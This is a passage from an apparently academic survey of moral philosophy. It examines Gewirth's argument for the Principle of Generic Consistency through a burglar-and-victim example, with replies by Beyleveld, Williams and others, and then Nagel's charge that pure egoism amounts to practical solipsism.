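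Beyleveld then argues that the assumption of impartiality only gave Albert the same attitude to Brenda's need as he must have to his own. If having that attitude to her need amounts to granting her rights, then having it to his own must amount to claiming rights for himself. He must have this attitude to his own need whether or not he is impartial, so Beyleveld concludes that every agent must claim the generic rights.

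The argument is ingenious, but it is inconsistent about who has the duty. Let O(*x*, *y*) mean that *x* ought to protect *y*'s generic conditions, unless *y* is willing to lose them.

| Source of the judgement | What Albert must accept |
|---|---|
| Stage I | O(Albert, Albert) |
| Stage I, if Albert is impartial | O(Albert, Brenda) |
| Stage II, if it succeeds | O(Brenda, Albert) |

O(Albert, Brenda) gives Brenda a right because it puts a duty on someone other than her, whereas O(Albert, Albert) puts a duty only on Albert himself. Suppose a man ought to water his own tomatoes and decides to treat his neighbour's tomatoes as his own. He then ought to water the neighbour's too, but it does not follow that the neighbour ought to water his. So the argument establishes a parallel attitude and not a right. Albert's concern for himself gives Brenda a claim on him when he extends it to her, but it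 was not originally a claim on her.

To reach O(Brenda, Albert), Albert would have to think that Brenda ought to be impartial as well. He might think so if he believed that everyone ought to be impartial, but that is a moral premise that an amoralist will not grant.

Beyleveld's reasoning is more persuasive when he uses it against people who do grant that premise. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) proclaims that all human beings are equal in dignity and rights. Beyleveld points out that it would be insincere to give someone a right to do something while denying her a right to the means of doing it, and the generic conditions are means to doing anything. He concludes that anyone who accepts the Declaration, including a judge interpreting a human rights treaty, must either apply the PGC or deny that human agents are equal in rights. This argument depends on stage I and impartiality,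 but not on stage II.

### Bambauer's defence of the prudential foundation

Christoph Bambauer defended Gewirth's use of prudential rights in a chapter of the same 2026 collection, "Reason and Moralities". He died in 2024, and Richter completed the chapter from his draft. Bambauer stresses how little Albert claims. A prudential right in Gewirth's sense is a right to be able to act at all, not a right to do anything in particular, such as keeping the silver.

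Bambauer also defends the order of Gewirth's explanation, in which Albert's right comes first and Brenda's duty follows from it. If the duty came first, he asks, where would it come from? If it came from a social role, as a doctor's duties do, it would hardly be a general moral requirement, and only an agent can occupy a role in the first place. If it came from Brenda's being an agent, it would have no priority over Albert's claim, since Albert is an agent too. Bambauer adds that the objection describes the two of them from outside, whereas Gewirth argues from inside Albert's point of view. That is a fair account of the method, but the difficulty about stage II also arises inside Albert's point of view, since he can ask himself whether his need gives Brenda a duty. Bambauer says that a claim to a right adds an "ought" to the judgement that freedom and well-being are good, so that the agent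 *ought* to be able to act freely and *ought* to be well. But those are still statements about Albert's condition and don't mention Brenda.

E. J. Bond argued in 1980 that the right presupposes a moral principle, and that a prudential right remains prudential even if everyone has it. Bambauer rejects the charge of circularity because he thinks the right gets its force from dialectical necessity rather than from a moral principle. He is more cautious about the charge that the right remains prudential. Gewirth took morality to consist of categorical requirements that protect people's most important interests, and the ability to act at all is plausibly one of those interests. Someone who believes in moral facts known by intuition may still refuse to call the result moral, and Bambauer concedes that Gewirth cannot strictly rule out this view. He adds that Kant, too, reaches respect for other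 people through a test of consistency rather than by first perceiving their value.

Bambauer's own addition to the argument is less successful. He claims that nobody can coherently deny that morality is possible, because denying something is an action, and if morality were impossible, action would be too. He links the two by saying that morality requires agents. But fire requires oxygen, and a room where fire is impossible may still contain oxygen. Bambauer needs the converse, that morality is possible wherever there are agents, and a sceptic who thinks that people act but that nothing could bind them morally denies this.

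### Why the rights include a right to help

Suppose that Brenda never locked the door. Albert fell down the cellar steps in the dark and broke his leg, and Brenda finds him there in the morning. If she merely refrains from interfering, he may die. On Gewirth's view, Albert must therefore claim both a negative right to freedom from interference and a positive right to help when he cannot keep the generic conditions by his own efforts.

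On Beyleveld's account, the right to help and the right against interference both rest directly on the same need. Albert needs Brenda's help with his broken leg as much as he needs her not to break the other one, so if need justifies his claim, it justifies both rights. Gewirth does not derive the right to help from the right against interference, but Beyleveld thinks *Reason and Morality* invites that misreading because Gewirth presents positive rights in a section about applying the PGC, after completing the argument for the principle. Beyleveld cites Jan Narveson's essay in the Regis collection as an example. Some of Gewirth's defenders, among them Roger Pilon, also deny that the argument supports positive rights.

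A libertarian could reply that harming people is worse than failing to help them. That may be true, but Albert cannot infer it from his need alone. Anyone who accepts Gewirth's argument for a right against interference will therefore find it hard to deny a right to be helped. Equally, if Albert's need does not give other people a duty to leave him alone, it does not give them a duty to rescue him either.

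Beyleveld limits the duty to help. Brenda has the duty only if she is able to help and would not have to give up generic conditions of her own that are as important as the ones she would protect. She may have to miss a day's work to get Albert to hospital, but she does not have to risk her life. Albert can also release her from the duty, but only by objecting to her help. If he is able to speak, she should therefore ask whether he wants it. If he is unconscious, she should help without waiting for a request. Beyleveld assigns many positive duties primarily to states and other institutions, which act on behalf of many individuals.

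## From my right to everyone's right

Suppose that stage II succeeds despite the objections to it. Albert must then hold that he has a right to freedom and well-being and that Brenda ought to respect it, but he has not yet granted her any right. Stage III is meant to show that he must grant her the same right, and that he contradicts himself if he still thinks he may take her silver.

### Being an agent is enough

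People usually claim rights on some particular ground. A tenant claims the use of a flat because she signed a lease, and someone without a lease has no such claim. Albert could try to claim freedom and well-being on a ground that Brenda does not share, such as being a man or belonging to an old family. Gewirth tries to rule out all such grounds with his argument from the sufficiency of agency. He concludes that Albert must think he has the right simply because he is an agent. In Gewirth's summary, which Toddington quotes, the "sufficient reason" for the claim is that the claimant is a prospective agent, meaning someone who acts now or will act later.

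Gewirth restated the argument in the early 1980s. Suppose Albert says that he has the right only because he is a man. He implies that if he were not a man, he would be an agent without the right. But according to stage II, every agent must claim the right, so Albert cannot accept that he could be an agent and lack it. The same reasoning rules out basing the right on race, profession, merit or anything else an agent could lack. Beyleveld stresses that the argument depends on Albert's *having* to claim the right. If Albert merely happened to claim it, he could base the claim on whatever he liked.

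Once Albert accepts that being an agent is enough in his own case, he must accept that it is enough in Brenda's. This follows from the meaning of "enough", and even Williams accepted it. Albert's position on the stairs is therefore as follows:

1. I have a right to freedom and well-being.
2. I have it because I am an agent, and being an agent is enough.
3. Brenda is an agent.
4. So Brenda has the same right, and I ought not to steal her silver or hit her to keep her quiet.
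5. I may steal her silver, and hit her if I have to.

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other. Albert can keep line 5 only by giving up line 2 and saying that he has the right because of something Brenda lacks. But then he implies that he could be an agent without having the right, and no agent may say that if stage II is sound. So the charge against him is that he implicitly denies being an agent when he thinks he may rob Brenda, even though he is acting for a purpose of his own as he creeps upstairs.

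### Claims for oneself and claims that bind others

At an auction, every bidder who wants a chair has reason to outbid the rest. This is true of each bidder, but no bidder has to help another one win. Beyleveld calls a commitment distributively universal if every agent must have it on its own behalf, as the bidders do. A commitment is collectively universal if every agent must also treat the other agents' commitments as binding on it. Applied to the generic rights, the difference looks like this:

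| Universalisation | What Albert must accept | What Brenda must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | "Brenda ought to respect my freedom and well-being" | "Albert ought to respect my freedom and well-being" |
| Collective | The same, and "I ought to respect Brenda's" | The same, and "I ought to respect Albert's" |

An amoralist can accept the distributive version without changing his plans. Albert can admit that Brenda must object to a burglary just as he would and is no less rational than he is. He denies only that her objection gives *him* a reason to leave.

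Stage III needs the collective version. In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, Beyleveld states the requirement as a formal principle: "Act in accord with the dialectically necessary normative commitments of all agents." Under this principle, if Brenda has to demand something as an agent, Albert must treat it as though he had to demand it himself. Beyleveld says that the whole argument consists in combining this principle with the instrumental principle. Most critics accept the instrumental principle and agree that Albert and Brenda both need freedom and well-being, but they deny that the formal principle follows from anything Albert has to accept.

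### Williams's objection

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams examined an argument modelled on Gewirth's, in which an agent claims a right to basic freedom because he necessarily wants it. Williams accepted the last step, from "I have this right because I am an agent" to "so do you". He thought the mistake came earlier, when the agent first claimed a right. Given what they want, Albert and Brenda can each reasonably say "Let nobody lock me up". But Brenda's reasons for saying it are not by themselves reasons for Albert to do anything. Wanting his own freedom would commit Albert to protecting hers only if he necessarily wanted her to be free as well, and he does not.

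Williams added that wanting something cannot be enough to make an agent claim a right to it. Albert wants the silver too, and his desire for freedom comes from wanting things like the silver. If wanting were enough, he would have to claim a right to the silver.

On Williams's reading, Kant avoids this difficulty by considering Albert purely as a rational agent, leaving out everything that distinguishes him from Brenda. Whatever Albert must accept under that description, Brenda must accept for the same reason. Williams thought that this leaves out too much, because nobody is only a rational agent. A rationalist therefore seems to face a dilemma, because a principle that starts from what real people want will not be impartial, and one that starts from pure rational agency will not bind real people.

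Beyleveld grants that Williams's criticisms are sound against the argument Williams constructed, but he denies that this argument is Gewirth's. As in his defence of prudential rights, Beyleveld separates what Albert needs for his own purposes from what Albert must accept in order to understand himself as an agent. He now adds that only commitments of the second kind bind other agents. Albert therefore does not have to take up Brenda's plan to go to college, and she does not have to recognise a right of his to her silver. On this view, the dilemma is false because Albert cannot be a particular burglar without also being an agent. Korsgaard makes an objection to Gewirth similar to Williams's and reaches shared reasons by another route.

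Beyleveld uses the same idea to answer two objections to the sufficiency of agency. He attributes one of them to J. Scheuermann, who wrote about Gewirth's prudential rights in 1987. According to this objection, when Albert calls himself an agent, he might mean "one of the beings who value their own purposes" or "the being who values Albert's purposes". Brenda is an agent only in the first sense, so if Albert's right depends on the second, he need not extend it to her. Beyleveld replies that Albert belongs to the class of agents whatever else he is, and that if Albert used "agent" to mean only himself, he could not even imagine other agents.

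Andrew Chitty objected in 2008 that universalising Albert's claim might give Brenda less than a right of her own. Chitty suggested that Albert might only have to accept that her freedom deserves protection so far as *his* willingness to act requires it, which would give him authority over her freedom as well as his own. Beyleveld answers that Albert has authority over his own freedom because he is an agent, not because he is Albert, so Brenda must have the same authority over hers.

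### Does the reply establish the collective step?

These replies show that Albert and Brenda have the same reason for making their claims. They do not yet show that Brenda's claim binds Albert. In *Williams’ False Dilemma*, Beyleveld tries to close this gap with what he calls the argument for dialectically necessary mutual recognition. It does not use stage II at all. In Albert's voice, it goes roughly like this:

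1. I must accept that I ought to defend my freedom and well-being, and that I ought to do so because I am an agent.
2. Brenda must accept the same about herself, and I must accept that she must.
3. Since I must accept this as an agent, the fact that I am an agent is the reason why Brenda must regard her own will as the supreme authority over her person.
4. So I must accept that authority too. If I interfere with her against her will, I put my will in its place.

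The third line is the weakest. Albert must accept that Brenda, if she is an agent, has purposes, since anyone who denied this would not understand what an agent is. But it does not follow that Brenda has purposes *because Albert is an agent*. Beyleveld moves from Albert's reason for accepting a claim to what makes the claim true, and here the two are different. Albert's agency may explain why he has to accept that Brenda has authority over herself, but it doesn't give her that authority.

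The fourth line has its own problem because "supreme authority" is ambiguous. Brenda alone decides whether to bid for a chair, but Albert may still outbid her. Similarly, he can agree that she alone decides whether to defend her freedom, and then overpower her. Beyleveld considers a related objection, which he credits to Colin Davies. If an earthquake made it impossible for Brenda to defend her freedom, it would no longer be true that she ought to defend it, and Albert could say the same if he overpowered her. Beyleveld replies that Albert, unlike an earthquake, has a will, and would be making Brenda's authority subject to it. But Albert can overpower Brenda simply by being stronger, without claiming any authority over her.

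Another version of the argument, by Beyleveld, starts from the right that Albert claims against Brenda. It requires that she be able to accept his claim as an agent, so he must leave room for her rights when he claims his own. This limits what he can sensibly demand of her, but burglary does not usually involve a demand, and Albert can take the silver while Brenda is asleep without asking for her agreement.

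All these arguments rely on the sufficiency of agency, and a comparison with geometry helps to show how much they can establish from it. Suppose a student draws an isosceles triangle and proves that its angles add up to 180 degrees, using only the fact that it is a triangle. She must accept the result for every triangle, including those with three unequal sides. Beyleveld is right that Albert is in a similar position. If Albert reached his conclusion using only the fact that he is an agent, he cannot restrict it to burglars.

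But an observer who used only the fact that Albert is an agent would conclude that Albert must claim rights *for himself*. The general form of this conclusion is that every agent must claim rights for itself, which is distributive universalisation. Albert himself concludes that he has the rights, but he also uses the premise that his purpose is good. To conclude that Brenda has them too, he would need the premise that *her* purposes are good, and so far nothing requires him to accept it.

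Beyleveld would answer that the requirement to claim rights comes from understanding what agency is, not from Albert's purposes. Yet under the instrumental principle, each agent ought to secure the means to its own ends. Albert can understand that principle perfectly and conclude only that he ought to look after himself and that Brenda ought to look after herself. So the reply to Williams assumes the collective step. That step would have been justified if stage II had shown that Albert's need gives Brenda a reason by a standard they share, but then, as Williams saw, hardly anything would be left for stage III to prove.

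### An agent who claims more because of greater intelligence

Suppose Albert is far more intelligent than Brenda and thinks that this entitles him to more. He might hold that only highly intelligent agents have the generic rights, or that all agents have them but his outweigh those of less intelligent people.

Richard Friedman and Arval Morris raised similar difficulties in comments on one of Gewirth's essays. Friedman asked why a rational agent should base his claim on something all agents share when he could base it on individual merit. Morris thought the theory was elitist because people differ in how capable they are as agents and so would have different rights under it.

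Gewirth answered Friedman with the argument from the sufficiency of agency. If Albert has the rights only because he is highly intelligent, he would lack them if he were dull. But he would still be an agent, so he would still have to claim them. In reply to Morris, Gewirth distinguished having the abilities of an agent from being one. Albert may plan better than Brenda, but he claims his rights because he has purposes he wants to fulfil, and she has purposes too. Gewirth called being an agent with such purposes "an absolute quality, not varying in degree".

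Gewirth complicated this reply by allowing that rights vary with ability among human beings who fall short of being agents, such as people with severe mental disabilities. If rights increase with ability up to the threshold of agency, Albert will ask why they stop increasing there. Gewirth answers that everyone above the threshold fully meets the definition of an agent. Beyleveld accepted the proportional view in 1991 but now regards it as a mistake. Rejecting it at least avoids the awkward comparison between rights below the threshold and rights above it.

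Gewirth could accept a limited version of the claim that Albert's rights outweigh Brenda's. He could allow Albert some privileges, such as first choice of the books in a library, because these would not deprive anybody of freedom or well-being. But Gewirth would object if these greater rights permitted Albert to lock Brenda up whenever her freedom was inconvenient. According to stage II, every agent, clever or not, must demand that others not interfere with it against its will. Albert would have to make this demand even if he were less clever, so Gewirth can again accuse him of contradicting himself.

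The dissertation *Reason and Morality: A Critique of Alan Gewirth's Argument for an Egalitarian Morality* argues that Gewirth failed to show that agency is the only sufficient condition an agent can offer for its claim to rights. If a narrower condition is available, an agent can universalise its claim and deny others equal rights without contradiction. If Albert says "I have these rights because I am a highly intelligent agent", he must respect the rights of every highly intelligent agent. He would also have to yield to a burglar cleverer than himself if rights increased with intelligence, but universalisation does not require him to concede anything to Brenda.

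This criticism seems right. Even if Stage II is sound, it shows only that a duller Albert would have to claim the rights, while Gewirth needs to show that he would have them. The actual Albert can say that if he were dull, reason would compel him to make the claim, but the claim would be false. It is odd to suppose that reason would force an agent into error, but supposing it does not contradict anything Albert now believes. Regan's Zeke reasoned in much the same way about the religious freedom he would demand if he converted.

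Beyleveld could object that the method forbids Albert to appeal to his intelligence, since not every agent is intelligent. But Albert can reply without appealing to it. He can say that he must claim the rights, but nobody has shown him what gives him the rights, so he sees no reason to extend them to Brenda. This reply does not support his claim to superiority. He has not explained why being good at reasoning should entitle anyone to other people's freedom, and the usual objections to that idea still stand. But those objections are moral, and Gewirth promised a refutation that did not depend on them.

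### What must be true for the principle to bind

Beyleveld has set out what must be true for the Principle of Generic Consistency to bind an agent in practice. With Albert as the agent, the conditions are:

1. Albert must accept the instrumental principle in order to understand himself as an agent.
2. There are generic conditions of agency.
3. The commitments that agents must accept are collectively universal, and not just distributively universal.
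4. If a principle is dialectically necessary for Albert, it binds him categorically, whatever he happens to want.
5. Albert is categorically bound to treat beings that behave like agents as agents.

Beyleveld adds a sixth condition, the sufficiency of agency, to support the third. If the first three conditions hold, Albert must accept the PGC. The fourth is needed to show that the PGC binds him, and the fifth to show that it binds him in his dealings with Brenda, even though he cannot prove that she is an agent.

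For the fourth condition, Gewirth relies on the argument he used to defend his modest result. In a passage of *Reason and Morality* that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he equates what a rational agent ought to do with what the agent is rationally justified in thinking he ought to do, and he equates this with what the agent logically must accept.

The first of these identifications is false of many ordinary decisions. A doctor may be fully justified in thinking that she ought to prescribe a drug when in one sense she ought not to, because the patient has an allergy that no test could have detected and the drug will be fatal. Gewirth can reply that Albert's case contains nothing like the hidden allergy. The argument for the PGC uses only what Albert can work out from being an agent, so he could be mistaken only if there were some moral fact that no agent could discover by reasoning.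 Someone who believes in such facts can still raise Stroud's objection that having to believe something does not make it true.

The other identification, between being justified in accepting a claim and being logically required to accept it, is too strong as a general account of justification, since people are justified in thinking many things that logic does not require them to think. But Gewirth needs only one direction of it, that Albert is justified in accepting whatever he logically must accept. This can fail when a person's premises are bad. Someone who believes that all swans are white, and that the bird in front of her is a swan, must either conclude that it is white or give up one of those beliefs. The premises of Gewirth's argument are supposed to be ones that no agent can give up. If they are, and every step is valid, Albert has as good a justification as he could ask for.

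David Enoch objected in 2006 that norms built into agency do not bind anyone who lacks an independent reason to value being an agent. Beyleveld replies that Albert remains an agent when he rejects the PGC and merely fails to understand what he is. If Albert asks why he should care about understanding himself as an agent, he is already treating himself as one, with attitudes that could move him to act. Beyleveld concludes that dialectical necessity is enough to justify a categorical "ought", and suggests that it may be all that such an "ought" consists in. This is a fair reply to an agent who claims to be indifferent to agency while asking what to do. But it does not help with the third condition, because an agent can take self-understanding very seriously without finding anything in it about Brenda.

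For the fifth condition, Beyleveld relies on a precautionary argument that he developed with Shaun Pattinson. Albert knows directly that he is an agent, but he knows only that Brenda behaves like one. He violates the PGC if he treats her as a non-agent when she is an agent, but not if he treats her as an agent when she isn't one. So he ought to treat her as an agent. The argument does not give full generic rights to Brenda's cat, because Albert can treat something as an agent only if it behaves like one. He still has some duties to the cat, because it has interests, such as staying alive, that he would have to protect as generic conditions if it appeared to be an agent.

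The argument assumes that treating a non-agent as an agent wrongs nobody, which is true when Albert and Brenda are alone in the house. It may not be true in a hospital with one free bed and two patients, one of whom is an agent while the other only appears to be. If a doctor gives the bed to the apparent agent, the real one could die. The doctor would need to judge how likely each patient is to be an agent, and she could not work out from the difference between Albert's two possible mistakes how much weight to give that likelihood.

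## Nagel's argument that self-interest alone is a kind of solipsism

Albert can follow Gewirth's argument a long way and still ask what Brenda's needs have to do with him. Nagel had already argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* that another person's interest can by itself give Albert a reason to act. Albert need not feel sympathy for that person, expect a favour in return or already want her to do well. Nagel thinks Albert is reasoning badly if he believes her interests give him no reason to act. Nagel uses "altruism" for any behaviour with this kind of motive, from heroic sacrifice to telling a stranger on a railway platform that her bag is open.

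The obvious objection comes from Hume, who held that reasoning moves nobody without a desire. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, sets out Nagel's reply, which distinguishes two sorts of desire. Some desires, such as hunger, come over us, and Nagel calls these unmotivated. Others are motivated, meaning that something else explains them, such as an earlier desire or a piece of reasoning. A hungry man who remembers that the shop shuts at six wants to leave the house at half past five. His hunger and his belief about the shop explain both why he wants to leave and why he does. Nagel therefore grants that anyone who acts on purpose wants to do what he does, but thinks this is true only in an empty sense, because the desire may result from the reason to act rather than provide it.

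### Prudence as the model

Nagel first applies this idea to prudence, which most people accept, including most amoralists. Suppose Albert's tooth doesn't hurt in March, but his dentist tells him that it will cause him terrible pain in June unless he has it filled now. If reasons depend on present desires, Albert has a reason to have the filling only if he now cares about June. If he doesn't care, he has no reason to prevent a pain that he will have a reason to avoid when it comes. Nagel thinks that the pain in June gives Albert a reason to have the filling in March, whatever he wants at the time.

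Nagel explains this by arguing that reasons are timeless. Albert has a reason to get the filling because it would save him pain at some time, and the date doesn't affect whether he has that reason. As Piper explains, Nagel divides a tensed judgement into two parts. If Albert says on 10 June "I have a reason to stop this pain now", he is judging tenselessly that he has a reason to stop his pain on 10 June, and adding that today is 10 June. The second part only places him in time. If he thought the pain gave him no reason until he could say that today is 10 June, he would be treating the present as the only time that is fully real. A prudent person regards the present as one time among others, all equally real, and herself as someone who lives through them.

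Piper illustrates a difficulty about timeless reasons with a woman who has to get to Chicago despite an airline strike on 15 May. One could object to Nagel that she cannot aim to get there *despite the strike* until she knows about it, so until then she has no reason to arrange other transport. But she already aimed to get to Chicago, and a friend who had heard the news could truthfully tell her that she had a reason to book a train. The example shows that a reason she doesn't know about cannot move her, which Nagel can accept.

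The comparison with prudence challenges an egoist who cares about his whole future but about nobody else. He thinks his reason to care about a pain depends entirely on whose it is, and not on when it occurs. If he may ask why he should care about another person's pain, someone else may ask why he should care in March about a pain he won't feel until June. He can answer that the pain in June will be his own. The analogy doesn't show that this difference is irrelevant, so Nagel needs a separate argument about persons.

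Nagel's argument about prudence also doesn't give Bauhn what he needed against Regan's Zeke. Under Nagel's principle, a future reason is also a present one, but Zeke denies that converting to the worship of Marduk would give him any good reason to worship Marduk.

### Subjective and objective reasons

Nagel gives a formal account of what a reason is. It is a predicate *R*, roughly a description that an event may or may not fit, such that for any person *p* and any event *A*:

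*If R is true of A, then p has a reason to promote A.*

To promote an event is, roughly, to help bring it about, and events include actions. Other reasons may outweigh this one. A reason is subjective if *R* contains *p* and objective if it does not. The same example can take either form:

| Kind of reason | *R* | Resulting principle |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "*A* would relieve *p*'s pain" | If *A* would relieve *p*'s pain, then *p* has a reason to promote *A* |
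| Objective | "*A* would relieve someone's pain" | If *A* would relieve someone's pain, then *p* has a reason to promote *A* |

Suppose Brenda has a headache and Albert has aspirin in his coat. Under the subjective principle, her headache gives her, but not Albert, a reason to see that she gets an aspirin. Under the objective principle, it gives both of them that reason.

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, says that a subjective reason contains a "free-agent variable", here the *p* inside *R*. She stresses that "subjective" does not mean illusory. Subjective reasons are alike for everyone, since anybody with a headache has one, but each belongs to a particular person, whereas objective reasons are common property. Nagel later adopted Derek Parfit's terms for this distinction, "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral".

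This formal test is not enough to establish altruism. The predicate "*A* would relieve Albert's pain" does not contain *p*, so a principle that gave everyone a reason to look after only Albert would count as objective. Nagel excludes such favouritism by asking how Albert would look from a standpoint where he is just one of the people in the world.

### From one person among others to reasons to help

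An everyday version of the argument is the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Korsgaard explains that Nagel would have a man who is tormenting a stranger imagine a stranger tormenting him. The man would dislike this and, according to Nagel, would also resent it. His resentment would include the thought that his dislike gave his tormentor a reason to stop. But to his tormentor he would be just some person or other. He therefore thinks that anyone's dislike of being tormented gives the tormentor a reason to stop, and he must apply this to his own victim.

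The question should trouble anyone who would feel such resentment. But a consistent amoralist, like Albert in the cellar, can dislike his treatment without resenting it. Nagel intends his main argument to work against this amoralist too, because it does not depend on how anyone would feel.

In Nagel's example, a man is about to step on the gouty toes of T. N., who therefore has a reason to move his foot. In T. N.'s voice, the argument goes roughly like this:

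1. I am one person among others who are equally real. So I can describe my whole situation from an impersonal standpoint, which includes every person but does not identify any of them as me.
2. So I must be able to make the same practical judgements about myself from that standpoint. "I have a reason to move my foot" becomes "T. N. has a reason to move his foot", together with the premise "I am T. N."
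3. When I judge in the first person that I have a reason, I accept a justification for doing or wanting something.
4. The impersonal judgement must also include accepting that justification, since it is the same judgement about the same person.
5. If my reason is subjective, the impersonal judgement does not include it. It says that T. N. is justified in wanting his foot out of the way, but it does not justify anyone else in wanting this.
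6. So my reasons must be objective, and other people's pain gives me reasons too.

Nagel calls the acceptance of a justification the "motivational content" of a judgement. This acceptance can be enough to explain an action, but it does not guarantee one. T. N., for example, may have a better reason to keep his foot where it is.

The fifth line also applies to general judgements. Piper considers the claim that each person has a reason to promote his or her own interests. This claim justifies each person in looking after one set of interests, but someone who leaves aside who he is cannot tell which set that is, and the claim gives him no reason to promote anyone else's.

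If T. N. has only subjective reasons, he accepts no justification for wanting his foot moved until he adds "I am T. N." But on Nagel's view, that premise only identifies which person he is, so T. N. would be relying on it for the whole justification as though there were something special about being him. Nagel calls this practical solipsism. Ordinary solipsists believe that theirs is the only mind, whereas a practical solipsist may say that other people exist and still reason as if he were more real than they are. Nagel uses "dissociation" for the resulting split between T. N.'s view of himself as "I" and his view of himself as someone. He regards the threat to his foot as a reason to act when he takes the first view, but can be indifferent to the same threat when he takes the second.

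### Does dissociation amount to solipsism?

An egoist can reply that he has never doubted the reality of other people. He can agree that Brenda's headache hurts as much as his and gives her as good a reason as his gives him. He denies only that her reason is also a reason for him. Nagel must show that this denial conflicts with the egoist's belief that other people are real, and not merely with altruism.

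Nicholas Sturgeon (1974), in *Altruism, solipsism, and the objectivity of reasons*, argued that Nagel had not shown that self-interest alone is a kind of solipsism. William Thomas (2026), in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, summarises Sturgeon's reconstruction of Nagel's argument. If a person accepts subjective reasons, his impersonal judgements do not motivate him as his first-person ones do, which makes him dissociated. Dissociation commits him to denying Sturgeon's Impersonality Thesis, that anything a person can say about himself in the first person can be said equally well in the third, and this denial is supposed to make him a solipsist. Sturgeon objected to these inferences, and Thomas thinks Sturgeon's most damaging criticism concerned what it takes for a judgement to motivate someone.

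Suppose a baseball player believes that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second, and knows that he is that runner. His belief can motivate him, even though it is in impersonal terms and the reason may be subjective. To deny this, Nagel needs two assumptions:

- A judgement motivates a person only if he recognises it as a judgement about what *he* has reason to promote, or can infer such a judgement from it with the help of his other beliefs.
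- A person who takes up the impersonal standpoint must ignore his knowledge of who he is.

According to Sturgeon, these assumptions together imply that no impersonal judgement can motivate anyone, because nobody at the impersonal standpoint could recognise a judgement as about himself. That would include judgements about objective reasons, so Nagel would fail his own test for solipsism. If Nagel drops the second assumption, the runner's subjective reason can motivate him again, and the runner is not dissociated.

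Nagel could answer that the two kinds of reason require different knowledge. If everyone has a reason to want T. N.'s foot moved, I can infer that I have one as long as I know that I am *someone*. If the reason is subjective, I also need to know that I am T. N. Nagel could therefore say that people at the impersonal standpoint know that they are someone but not which person they are. Judgements about objective reasons could then motivate them, while judgements about subjective reasons could not.

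That particular restriction is hard to justify. Sturgeon thought that Nagel should go further and exclude any knowledge of how to restate an impersonal judgement in personal terms. An egoist will object even to the narrower restriction. If a reason depends on who someone is, he cannot use it while ignoring who he is, just as he cannot follow directions to the station without knowing where he is standing. Insisting that a genuine reason must motivate him even then comes close to assuming that all reasons are objective, which is what Nagel set out to prove.

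Piper questions the link between dissociation and solipsism with a more ordinary example. A woman fervently believes that someone ought to clean up the garbage in her neighbourhood, but she isn't moved to do it because she doesn't think of herself as that "someone". She may still sympathise with her neighbours and have a strong sense that they are real, so she is dissociated from the impersonal standpoint without being a solipsist. Piper grants Nagel the weaker claim that accepting the impersonal standpoint on oneself undermines at least the assumptions about knowledge on which solipsism depends, but this doesn't give the woman a reason to pick up the garbage.

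She also doubts that Nagel has explained how a self-conception can lead to action. Even if an impersonal judgement contains a justification, accepting that justification is an event in a particular person's mind, and the judgement's rational content cannot guarantee that it will happen. A Humean can add that people will be moved by the thought that they are one person among many only if they want to see themselves that way. Piper thinks Nagel has at least suggested that the event which moves them need not be a desire. Sturgeon's criticism is more serious than hers because it concerns whether people must accept the argument at all, while hers mainly concerns whether they will act on it.

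### Nagel's retreat

If Nagel's argument worked, it would have demanding consequences. Piper worries that it would make altruism rationally required in every case, since other people's interests always provide objective reasons to help them. This seems slightly too strong. Albert's own needs also provide objective reasons, so he may keep his last aspirin if his headache is worse than Brenda's. But he would have to give a stranger's headache as much weight as an equally bad one of his own. Nagel soon stopped claiming that reason requires this much impartiality.

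Nagel said in a postscript, which Korsgaard quotes, that his argument showed only that there are "objective reasons corresponding to all subjective ones". The original subjective reasons might keep some independent force. Albert's headache would then give everyone a reason to want him to have an aspirin, and might give Albert a further reason of his own.

Nagel retreated further in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he accepted that some subjective reasons have no objective counterpart. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a good reason to climb it, but his desire does not give other people a reason to help him. Nagel also allowed for special obligations to family and community, and for traditional restrictions on how people may treat others, such as the rule against killing someone even to achieve a better result. Korsgaard believes that criticisms of utilitarianism influenced Nagel,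 especially Williams's complaint that it prevents people from being guided by the commitments that make them who they are.

This retreat undermines the original charge of solipsism. In 1970, Nagel objected that a person who accepts a subjective reason cannot keep its motivating force when he views himself impersonally. That is true of the climber. Other people can understand why he wants to reach the top without wanting him to get there, and he can do the same if he sets aside the fact that he is the climber. If he is not a solipsist, accepting a subjective reason does not by itself make someone a solipsist. Nagel needs a different objection to an egoist who accepts only subjective reasons.

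His later objection relies on examples such as pain. In *The View from Nowhere*, he writes that "suffering is a bad thing, period, and not just for the sufferer". He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks how the pain of the man groaning in the next bed could give him any reason to want that man to have one. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the other man's pain is just as awful and its awfulness is a reason to want it relieved.

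Nagel no longer argues that someone who rejects this reason must contradict himself. He now allows that Hume's man, who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, may be consistent, but he calls the preference unreasonable. This will not persuade an amoralist who sees nothing unreasonable in ignoring other people's pain. But Nagel has a point when he objects to the demand for proof, because it is hard to think of a premise more certain than the claim that the other man's pain is a reason to help him.

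It is less clear what makes such a reason objective. Korsgaard distinguishes two answers, which she calls Objective Realism and Intersubjectivism. According to Objective Realism, the badness of pain is there for everyone and does not depend on what anyone values. According to Intersubjectivism, the sufferer's reason begins as his own, and other people come to share it because of the attitude they take towards him. Objective Realism makes it natural to add up different people's pains and treat the total as worse than any one pain. For an Intersubjectivist, everything bad is bad *for* somebody, and there may be nobody for whom the total is bad. Korsgaard thinks the argument of *The Possibility of Altruism* is compatible with Intersubjectivism, although Nagel often seems to be an Objective Realist.

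### Thomas's attempt to revive the argument

Some philosophers returned to the solipsism argument after Nagel had given it up. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, called egoism "wickedly hard to refute" and examined a version he named the Argument from Dissociation, which holds that my pain seems bad when I reflect on it, even if I do not consider its relation to me. Powell (2005), in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argued that Nagel's argument fails and that any argument of its kind must fail too. The egoist's reply gives Powell's conclusion some support, because an egoist can accept that other people are equally real and still ask why their reasons should be his.

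Thomas, an undergraduate at Trinity College, Cambridge, accepts that Sturgeon refuted Nagel's version of the argument but thinks a more direct one can reach the same conclusion. He asks what someone would know if she knew everything, rather than which judgements motivate people.

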